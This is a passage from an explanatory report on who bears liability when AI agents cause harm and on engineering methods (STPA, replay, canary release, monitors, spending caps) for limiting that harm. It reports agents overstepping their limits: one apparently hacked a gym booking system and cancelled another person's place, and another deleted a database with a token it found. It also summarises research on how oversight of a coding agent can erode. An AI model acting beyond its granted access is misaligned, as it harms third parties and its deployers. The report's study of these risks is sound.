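Under Article 25, which the EU amended in 2026, a deployer becomes a provider when it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If the retailer adapted its refund agent to rank job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in this way. The rule requires this sharing only when the new use is high-risk, so opening wholesale accounts would not trigger it.

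The high-risk rules do not yet apply. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Product liability without fault

People harmed by an AI agent may have a claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including software supplied as an online service, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

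A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so an agent that acts exactly as designed can still be defective. Foresight matters mostly for one defence. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a manufacturer can avoid liability if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This test is stricter than ordinary unforeseeability because it depends on what anyone could have discovered. A supplier can't use the defence just because it never looked for the defect. If a trial order for 500 kettles would have revealed the defect, existing knowledge was enough to discover it.

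The defence must also hold as long as the product remains within the manufacturer's control. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a manufacturer that can still supply updates normally keeps that control. Suppliers of online agents would therefore have to keep up with what others learn about such systems after the sale.

The directive would not help the retailer, because only natural persons can claim under it. It covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that it does not cover lost money, and most of the losses in the refund case fall outside it.

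A directive applies to companies through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three of the 27 member states as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and five with no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Matheson reported that Ireland had still not published a draft, although its government expected to be on time. The national laws will also differ on the defence for undiscoverable defects, which Finland excludes altogether and Germany mostly keeps.

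### Negligence and authority

In common-law countries, people harmed through carelessness can sue in negligence. The defendant must have failed to take reasonable care, and the harm must be of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Two British cases show how courts have decided which harms were foreseeable.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, the vapour exploded, and a boy was badly burned. The House of Lords found for the boy because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of molten chemicals and caused a reaction that nobody then knew was possible. The liquid erupted and burned a worker, who lost his case because only a splash had been foreseeable.

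The batch refund is more like the lamp case, since overpaying on a large order was a foreseeable kind of loss. But the two cases also show that the result depends heavily on how the harm is described. A splash would have burned the worker too, so the court could have called burns from the vat foreseeable. If the retailer sued its supplier, it would mostly have to rely on its contract, because courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

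Under agency law, an agent's act binds the principal if it falls within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the principal gave the agent, and apparent authority is what outsiders can reasonably infer from the principal's conduct. The wholesale refund seems to fall within both, because the retailer told the agent to pay such claims and presented it to wholesale buyers as the one handling them. Agency law has no direct counterpart to effective authority. The token in PocketOS's files let an agent delete a database, but leaving a token in a file doesn't give an agent permission to use it.

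Courts can apply these rules to software only by analogy. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that an agency relationship requires both sides to consent, which current language-model agents cannot properly do. Some legal scholars therefore prefer to treat an agent's failures as product defects. Gabison and Xian think more autonomous agents are closer to services, for which negligence combined with vicarious liability may be more suitable. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for what workers do within their jobs, even if the employer was careful. A deployer could also be liable for its own carelessness if it chose an agent without due diligence or failed to monitor it.

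The more closely an agent followed its instructions, the harder it is for the deployer to deny responsibility for the result. A company whose agent broke the rules can at least argue that the agent exceeded its authority.

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in his family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, posted on another page of the site, did not allow such refunds after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

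The chatbot's wrong answer was a fault, and Moffatt himself acted on it, so this is not a pure case of an agent acting as designed. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Still, its reasoning suggests that the retailer would have trouble telling a wholesale buyer that the agent was responsible for the refund. The reasoning does not help divide the loss between the retailer and its supplier.

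### The gym booking

The gym booking raises harder questions, because the person who lost out had no dealings with the agent or its user. IBTimes UK identifies three offences in Australia's Criminal Code that might apply, with maximum sentences of two to ten years. All three require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew had asked whether he could move up a waiting list. No charges were reported.

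Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) questions whether the user could have been much more careful, since companies constantly advertise agents for making bookings and hardly anyone would think to forbid hacking. That is fair for his first request, but by the time he asked about the waiting list, the agent had already got past the gym's limit on advance bookings, so further overreach was easier to foresee.

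Several parties could be targets of a civil claim. The table uses the new EU rules as a comparison, although they would not govern an Australian case:

| Party | Reason to hold it liable | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew | He ran the agent and had seen it get round one limit | He asked a question and did not explicitly approve a cancellation |
| OpenClaw's developers | Their program let the model act on the gym's system | The EU rules exclude open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity |
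| Anthropic | Its model produced the plan | It could not know that this gym's system lacked a basic check |
| The booking software's supplier | Its system let anyone cancel anyone's place, and under the EU rules an intruder's part in the harm does not reduce liability | A lost place on a waiting list is not damage that those rules cover |

The difficulty in the last row would defeat a claim against any of the four parties under the EU rules. A negligence claim over a lost place would hardly be worth bringing. If an agent cancelled a stranger's hospital appointment in the same way, a court would have to decide how much each party should have foreseen, which none of these rules makes clear.

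### Who should bear the remaining loss

If everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway, someone still has to bear the loss. There are good arguments for choosing either the developer or the deployer.

The argument for holding developers liable is that they can spread the cost over all their customers, see failures across many settings, and fix some problems once in the model for every deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues warn, from American experience with software, that suppliers can weaken safety by passing responsibility to users, who lack control over the product. Liability without fault also spares victims from proving what went wrong inside a system they cannot inspect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".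 The parliament is split over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI.

The argument for holding deployers responsible is that they choose the setting, decide how much authority to grant the agent, and keep the profit. Making the developer pay would also give deployers less reason to be careful. Suppose a supplier covers 1,000 retailers against a $15,000 loss. Half of them consult their wholesale staff and have a 0.2% chance of the loss each year, and the other half have a 1.8% chance. A fair annual charge would be $30 for a careful retailer and $270 for a careless one. If the supplier cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $150, so the careful retailers subsidize the careless ones.

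Gabison and Xian, citing the economist Ronald Coase's theorem, argue that the companies could settle liability by contract if legislators and courts first make clear who is liable by default. But contracts tend to favour whoever writes them. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client. A contract between a developer and a deployer also doesn't protect outsiders whom the agent harms, such as a person on a waiting list.

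When harm comes from a change of setting, the case for holding the deployer responsible seems stronger, at least between two businesses. The retailer decided to open wholesale accounts and could have capped the refunds. It would be different if the supplier had advertised the agent for wholesale use or concealed a limitation it knew about. Outsiders had no say in where the agent was used or what authority it had, and they cannot be expected to work out which company's knowledge was missing, so they should be able to claim from either company and leave the two to divide the cost.

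Neither arrangement works well when many agents share the same error. The supplier in the example would expect to pay $150,000 in an average year, but it would owe $15 million if all 1,000 agents mishandled the same new kind of claim at once. If that bankrupted the supplier, the retailers would bear the loss.

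## Finding the hazards before deployment and limiting the harm after it

Deciding whether the supplier or the retailer pays for a loss doesn't reduce the loss. The retailer would do better to find the batch problem before the agent starts paying wholesale buyers, and to limit the losses from any problems it misses.

### STPA in four steps

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in advance. It builds on STAMP, her model of accidents as failures of control, so analysts look for dangerous actions as well as parts that might break.

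Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps:

1. Name the losses, meaning damage to anything the people concerned value, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming back up.
3. List the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Find how each unsafe action could arise.

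A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. If a chemical plant releases toxic gas, the wind may carry it towards the town or away from it. The plant's designers can't control the wind, so they treat the release as the hazard and try to prevent it. Each hazard can be rewritten as a constraint that rules it out. For example, "aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance", and a second constraint covers what must happen if they do get too close. The handbook advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard because it doesn't identify the state to prevent.

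*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) lists four types of unsafe control action. A controller can fail to give a necessary command, give a wrong or inadequate one, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) uses nearly the same types as headings in a table that analysts fill in for each command.

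### The refund agent under STPA

The retailer could start with three losses: it refunds goods that work, an honest customer gets no refund, or a faulty appliance injures someone. One hazard that could lead to the first loss is that the retailer commits money for goods nobody has examined. It may accept this for one $40 kettle, because examining it could cost more than the refund, but not for 500 kettles.

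In the control structure, the product team controls the agent through its instruction and refund limit, and the agent controls the payment system. The agent gets feedback from the order record, the customer's report and the payment confirmation. A diagram of the structure would show that the agent learns about the condition of the goods only from the customer claiming the refund. The wholesale staff, who used to check samples, would not appear in it.

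For the command "pay a refund", the four types could produce these cases:

| Type of unsafe action | What could happen in wholesale | Why households did not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A buyer stores kettles for six weeks before opening them, finds leaks, and gets no refund because 30 days have passed | Households usually open a parcel within days |
| Given wrongly | A buyer finds four leaking kettles and reports the batch, and the agent refunds all 500 | One report covered one kettle |
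| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | A buyer has 60 days to pay an invoice and reports faults on day 20. The agent refunds money the buyer has not yet paid | Households pay when they order |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | A buyer opens a few cartons each day and files a new claim each evening. The agent keeps paying for weeks without anyone examining the batch | Households seldom make several claims on one order |

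Working through the types adds three problems to the one already known. A team worried about overpaying would probably have missed the late claim, since it harms the buyer. The last type suits continuous actions such as braking better than single payments, so the table groups a run of refunds as one action. STPA gives analysts a reason to ask about timing, but they still need wholesale staff to tell them that buyers store goods and buy on credit.

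For the fourth step, Falzone and Treynor Sloss sort the causes into four groups. Applied to the $15,000 refund, they could be:

- The controller behaves wrongly. The agent treats 500 kettles on one order line as one item.
- The feedback is wrong or missing. Nothing tells the agent how many kettles leak.
- The command does not arrive. The buyer corrects the report and the agent cancels the refund, but the cancellation gets stuck in a queue.
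- The controlled system behaves wrongly. The agent orders a $120 credit, but the payment system can only refund a whole order line.

A better instruction would help with the first cause but not the last. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that the best remedy under STAMP is a redesign that removes the hazard. The retailer could, for example, pay wholesale buyers only for kettles that its warehouse has received and tested.

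Google's experience suggests that feedback deserves particular attention. Its quota rightsizer is a program that reduces the computing resources reserved for an internal service if the service consistently uses less than its quota. In 2021 the usage figure it received for a critical service was far too low, so it calculated a much smaller quota, as designed. Google held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but no one received notice of it. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that engineers had given the quota calculation a lot of attention but understood the usage figures less well.

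Google reports that STPA has found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems, with each analysis taking engineer-weeks of work. This is the company's own account of its work, and it doesn't measure how many outages the analyses prevented. Still, design flaws are easier to fix early, and Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes finding them before anyone has written code.

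### STPA on language-model agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the refund case. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses details of the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as it should.

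The team listed everyone affected, including the other people at the meeting, and used what each of them values to identify possible losses. It then wrote rules that software outside the agent could apply to every tool call. Each rule blocks an action, requires one, allows one without asking the user, or makes the user confirm it first. The team wanted to reserve confirmation for doubtful or high-stakes actions, because people who get too many requests start ignoring them.

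Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a formal model, using software that searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the rules still allowed ordinary rescheduling. But they have not yet tested the rules on a running agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If a tool mislabels the medical appointment as public, the rule against sending private data does not apply.

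In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger system, a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. Using STPA, they found that a correct order to shut the agent down could arrive after the damage is done, because of a slow decision procedure or a warning stuck in a queue.

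They also used a method called FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which looks for harm from ordinary variation in how people and systems work. It added several problems in which no single control fails:

- People grant more exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that have caught nothing, and review more changes in the same time. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all weaken control together.
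- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitors are still calibrated to the old one.
- The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code and look for what it has led them to expect.

These problems are hard to find by analyzing only the intended controls. Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm any of them inside a company, and their analysis covered only part of a full STPA. They also warn that other analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards.

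Language models can do some of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. Five controllers with four commands each and four types of unsafe action would give 80 slots. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why none applies. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system.

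These counts don't show how many of the hazards are real. The slots also can't make up for a controller that nobody drew, such as the wholesale staff. The results depended heavily on the choice of model. When the team applied the tool to its own design, a strong pair of models recovered all eight principles for governing such tools, and a weaker pair recovered three. An apparent early jump in coverage disappeared when the team repeated the test under fixed settings.

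*Unsafe at any AUC* leaves open whether STAMP needs changes for systems that learn their behaviour from examples rather than follow written procedures. It also warns that people may consider a system proven safe because it passed a detailed analysis.

### Comparing the old setting with the new one

An STPA describes a system in one setting, so the retailer needs a way to tell which parts of it still hold after a change. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a versioned record that links the case for trusting a system to its evidence, assumptions, approved scope and owners, and to the conditions that would invalidate it. A small retailer could manage with a table:

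| Assumption | Evidence from households | Evidence from wholesale | Sign that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report of a fault applies to everything in the claim | 200 old claims, all for single items | Past settlements contradict it | A claim covers more than one unit | Send the claim to wholesale staff, who check a sample |
| A mistaken refund costs about $40 | A year of payments | One order was worth $15,000 | A refund would exceed $500 | Hold the payment until a clerk approves it |
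| The customer has already paid | The shop takes payment with each order | Some buyers have 60 days to pay | The invoice has an open balance | Reduce the invoice instead of paying out |

The wholesale column would have stopped the launch, or at least delayed it for a discussion. Software can check for each sign before a payment, which makes the signs more useful than a general warning that wholesale is different. The retailer would also need to name someone to keep each row up to date.

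The checks themselves can fail. If the invoicing system doesn't respond, the agent shouldn't assume the balance is zero. Song distinguishes a search that found nothing from a failed search and an outdated record. If necessary evidence is missing, the agent should hold off on deciding and report what is missing, or pass the case to a person.

The main weakness of such a list is that people can only include assumptions they recognise. During the year of household refunds, "one report means one kettle" would have seemed too obvious to mention.

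### The outer loop, from replay to full release

Tests on real cases can expose assumptions that nobody wrote down. Krentsel and colleagues propose an "outer loop" that uses evidence from people and from deployment to revise the requirements, which stay fixed during ordinary writing and testing. They designed it for software that agents produce, but most of it also applies to an agent that pays refunds.

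The first stage is replay, in which the retailer runs the agent on past wholesale claims with payments switched off and compares its refunds with what the staff paid. In a case like the kettle batch, the agent would refund $15,000 where the staff had credited $120. The retailer would see that something was wrong even if nobody had thought of samples in advance. A replay of household claims alone could not have shown the problem.

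A language model's behaviour varies between runs, so Song requires an agent to pass repeated trials of the same scenario. An agent that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 trials in a row. Song also sets a separate requirement for each scenario, because an average can improve while something important gets worse. In one example, accuracy rises from 86% to 91% while a new 4% regression appears on a rule such as the one against leaking personal data.

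Next the agent runs in parallel on live claims, recording what it would have paid while the staff still settle every claim. This tests it on current customers and products that old records may lack. However, customers see only the staff's decisions, so neither replay nor a parallel run shows how they would respond to an agent that pays within seconds.

In the third stage, which engineers call a canary release, the agent handles a small group of real accounts. If it handles only two wholesale claims a day instead of 40, the earlier estimate of a $336,000 loss over 14 days falls to $16,800. However, rare problems take longer to find. A problem that affects one claim in 1,000 would appear about once every 500 days in the small group, compared with once every 25 days at full volume.

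If the trial with the small group goes well, the retailer extends the agent in steps, with automatic checks and a rollback procedure it has already tested. Rollback restores the earlier version of the agent but doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out. Song recommends restoring the prompts, tools, knowledge and policies together, since a change to any of them may have caused the problem.

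Staged release may work less well for agents than for ordinary software. A web service that crashes sets off an alarm within minutes, but a refund that an agent issues wrongly looks like any other successful payment. The canary stage, when only a small share of users get the new version, is therefore not much use unless someone checks whether the refunds were correct.

### Monitors and revision

After release, the retailer should check whether its assumptions still hold, as well as monitoring results. A change in the assumptions can give earlier warning than refund totals and complaints, which may rise only once a loss is under way. The wholesale buyer ordered the 500 kettles 20 days before reporting the fault, so a monitor that flagged unusually large orders would have given the retailer almost three weeks to consider how to settle a claim.

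Krentsel and colleagues stress that people must choose a response to each alert beforehand, such as stopping the rollout or returning claims to clerks. They also warn that monitors written from the same requirements as the agent may have the same omissions, so operators need independent measurements. The retailer could test some of the returned kettles and compare the number that leak with the number it refunded.

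After an incident, the team preserves the evidence and then works out what needs to change. If the agent broke a recorded rule, the team corrects the agent and adds a test. If the rules allowed something people reject, the team revises the rules. If conditions differed from what the team had assumed, it revises the assumptions, tests and monitors. The team then repeats the tests and the gradual release.

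The batch refund calls for a rule about samples and a trial that includes wholesale claims. A rule against refunding 500 kettles would still let the agent refund 300 toasters. But if people add rules after each incident, the rules can accumulate and conflict, as they did in earlier AI's rule-based expert systems. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want each lesson to have a scope, an owner and conditions for reviewing it.

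### Why more automated reviewers may not help

The retailer could instead have a second agent check every refund. If that agent has only the instruction and the order record, it can confirm that the claim arrived within 30 days and that the refund doesn't exceed the order's value. It would then have no written reason to reject the $15,000 payment.

If three reviewers each independently catch 90% of breaches of the written rules, together they miss only one breach in 1,000. They could still approve every batch refund, because batch refunds don't break those rules. Krentsel and colleagues argue that reviewers who share the same requirements, assumptions and context also share blind spots, but they give no measurements. A capable reviewer might still find 500 kettles odd, but the retailer can't rely on that, especially if both agents run on similar models.

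The reviewer would benefit more from different evidence, such as past settlements or test results from the warehouse. A human reviewer also needs some independence from the agent. Krentsel and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the agent's recommendation, which could reduce the anchoring effect that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

### What the measures cost and how well they work

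The earlier formula for loss multiplied the number of requests, the share handled wrongly, the amount per mistake and the days until somebody notices. Each measure acts mainly on one of these:

| Measure | What it mainly reduces | Main cost | Evidence on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Share handled wrongly | Engineers' time, up to weeks for a complex system | Paper analyses and a formal model; the evidence from working systems is borrowed from Google's other software |
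| Assumption list | Share handled wrongly | Time with staff who know the business, and upkeep | No measured effect; borrowed from safety engineering |
| Replay and parallel running | Share handled wrongly | A test copy, and staff who still do the work | Borrowed from software testing |
| Small group and gradual release | Requests exposed to a mistake | A slower launch and closer checking | Borrowed from software operations |
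| Monitors | Days until somebody notices | False alarms and staff to respond | Mostly borrowed from software operations |
| Revision after an incident | Share handled wrongly next time | Investigation and repeated tests | Single cases with coding agents; the wider procedure is borrowed |
| Limits on authority | Amount per mistake | Delayed or blocked honest requests | Individual incidents; otherwise borrowed from security engineering |

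There is some direct evidence that better-written rules change behaviour. The storage agent that used up its memory budget left some memory free once its specification required it to. In the experiment by Tetteh and colleagues, rules derived with STPA raised a language model's average safety score on 20 adversarial prompts from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no such difference. This was a small test of an analysis tool, and it doesn't show that the same rules would prevent losses in a business.

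There is especially little research on how agents are affected by changes over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, placing 105 under behaviour and only 14 under whether a system remains valid over time. These figures are rough because a single reviewer screened the papers and the review did not assess their quality. But validity over time is the subject that matters most when a retailer gives an old agent new customers.

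Mirto and colleagues add that borrowed methods may need changes for agents, because conventional testing tends to assume that repeating a test gives the same result and that people can show a system is correct before releasing it.

### Limits that work without a prediction

One objection to all these methods is that no analysis can list what nobody knows about. STPA covers only the losses and controllers people think of, and an assumption list includes only the assumptions they recognise. Replay and parallel running can uncover surprises, but only those in past or current cases. For example, they could not have revealed that a court ruling two years later would turn old refunds into evidence against the retailer.

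The objection is correct, but some protections don't require anyone to predict the mistake. The cap on wholesale refunds, for example, would limit them to $2,000 a day even if the agent got every claim wrong for a reason nobody had imagined.

Restricting an agent's access and activity also limits the harm it can do. An agent that can only access household accounts can't mishandle a wholesale claim, and one that can send only 20 emails an hour can't mislead 10,000 customers overnight. The deployer can also require approval or a delay for actions that are hard to undo. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) groups spending caps and narrow permissions with trial runs and later corrective actions. It notes that stricter rules reduce catastrophic risk but may block harmless cases.

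*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) proposes checking each action against a policy and the current state of the system before the action takes effect. It contrasts this with rules derived from STPA, which require people to list hazards during design. The contrast is only partly convincing, because someone still has to write the policy. People can set a spending cap without predicting how the agent will lose money, but they have to recognise that money is at stake. They still need the first step of STPA, naming the losses, because a cap on refunds won't stop an agent from sending one customer's address to another.

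An agent can also treat an unfamiliar case as a reason to stop. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 should ask a person before its first four-figure refund. This would work even if nobody had predicted wholesale orders. They would allow the agent only reversible actions if no one is available to answer.

Being able to reverse an action helps only if someone finds out about it in time. Google's quota reduction was reversible for several weeks, but the delay didn't help because no one knew about the pending change. A held refund should therefore be sent to a named person who can reject it before the deadline.

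A single deployer's limits also don't contain an error that many deployers share. If 1,000 retailers each cap their refunds at $2,000 a day, one faulty update could cost them $2 million a day together. No retailer can cap that total, but their common supplier can reduce it by releasing each update to ten retailers first, which would limit the initial losses to $20,000 a day.
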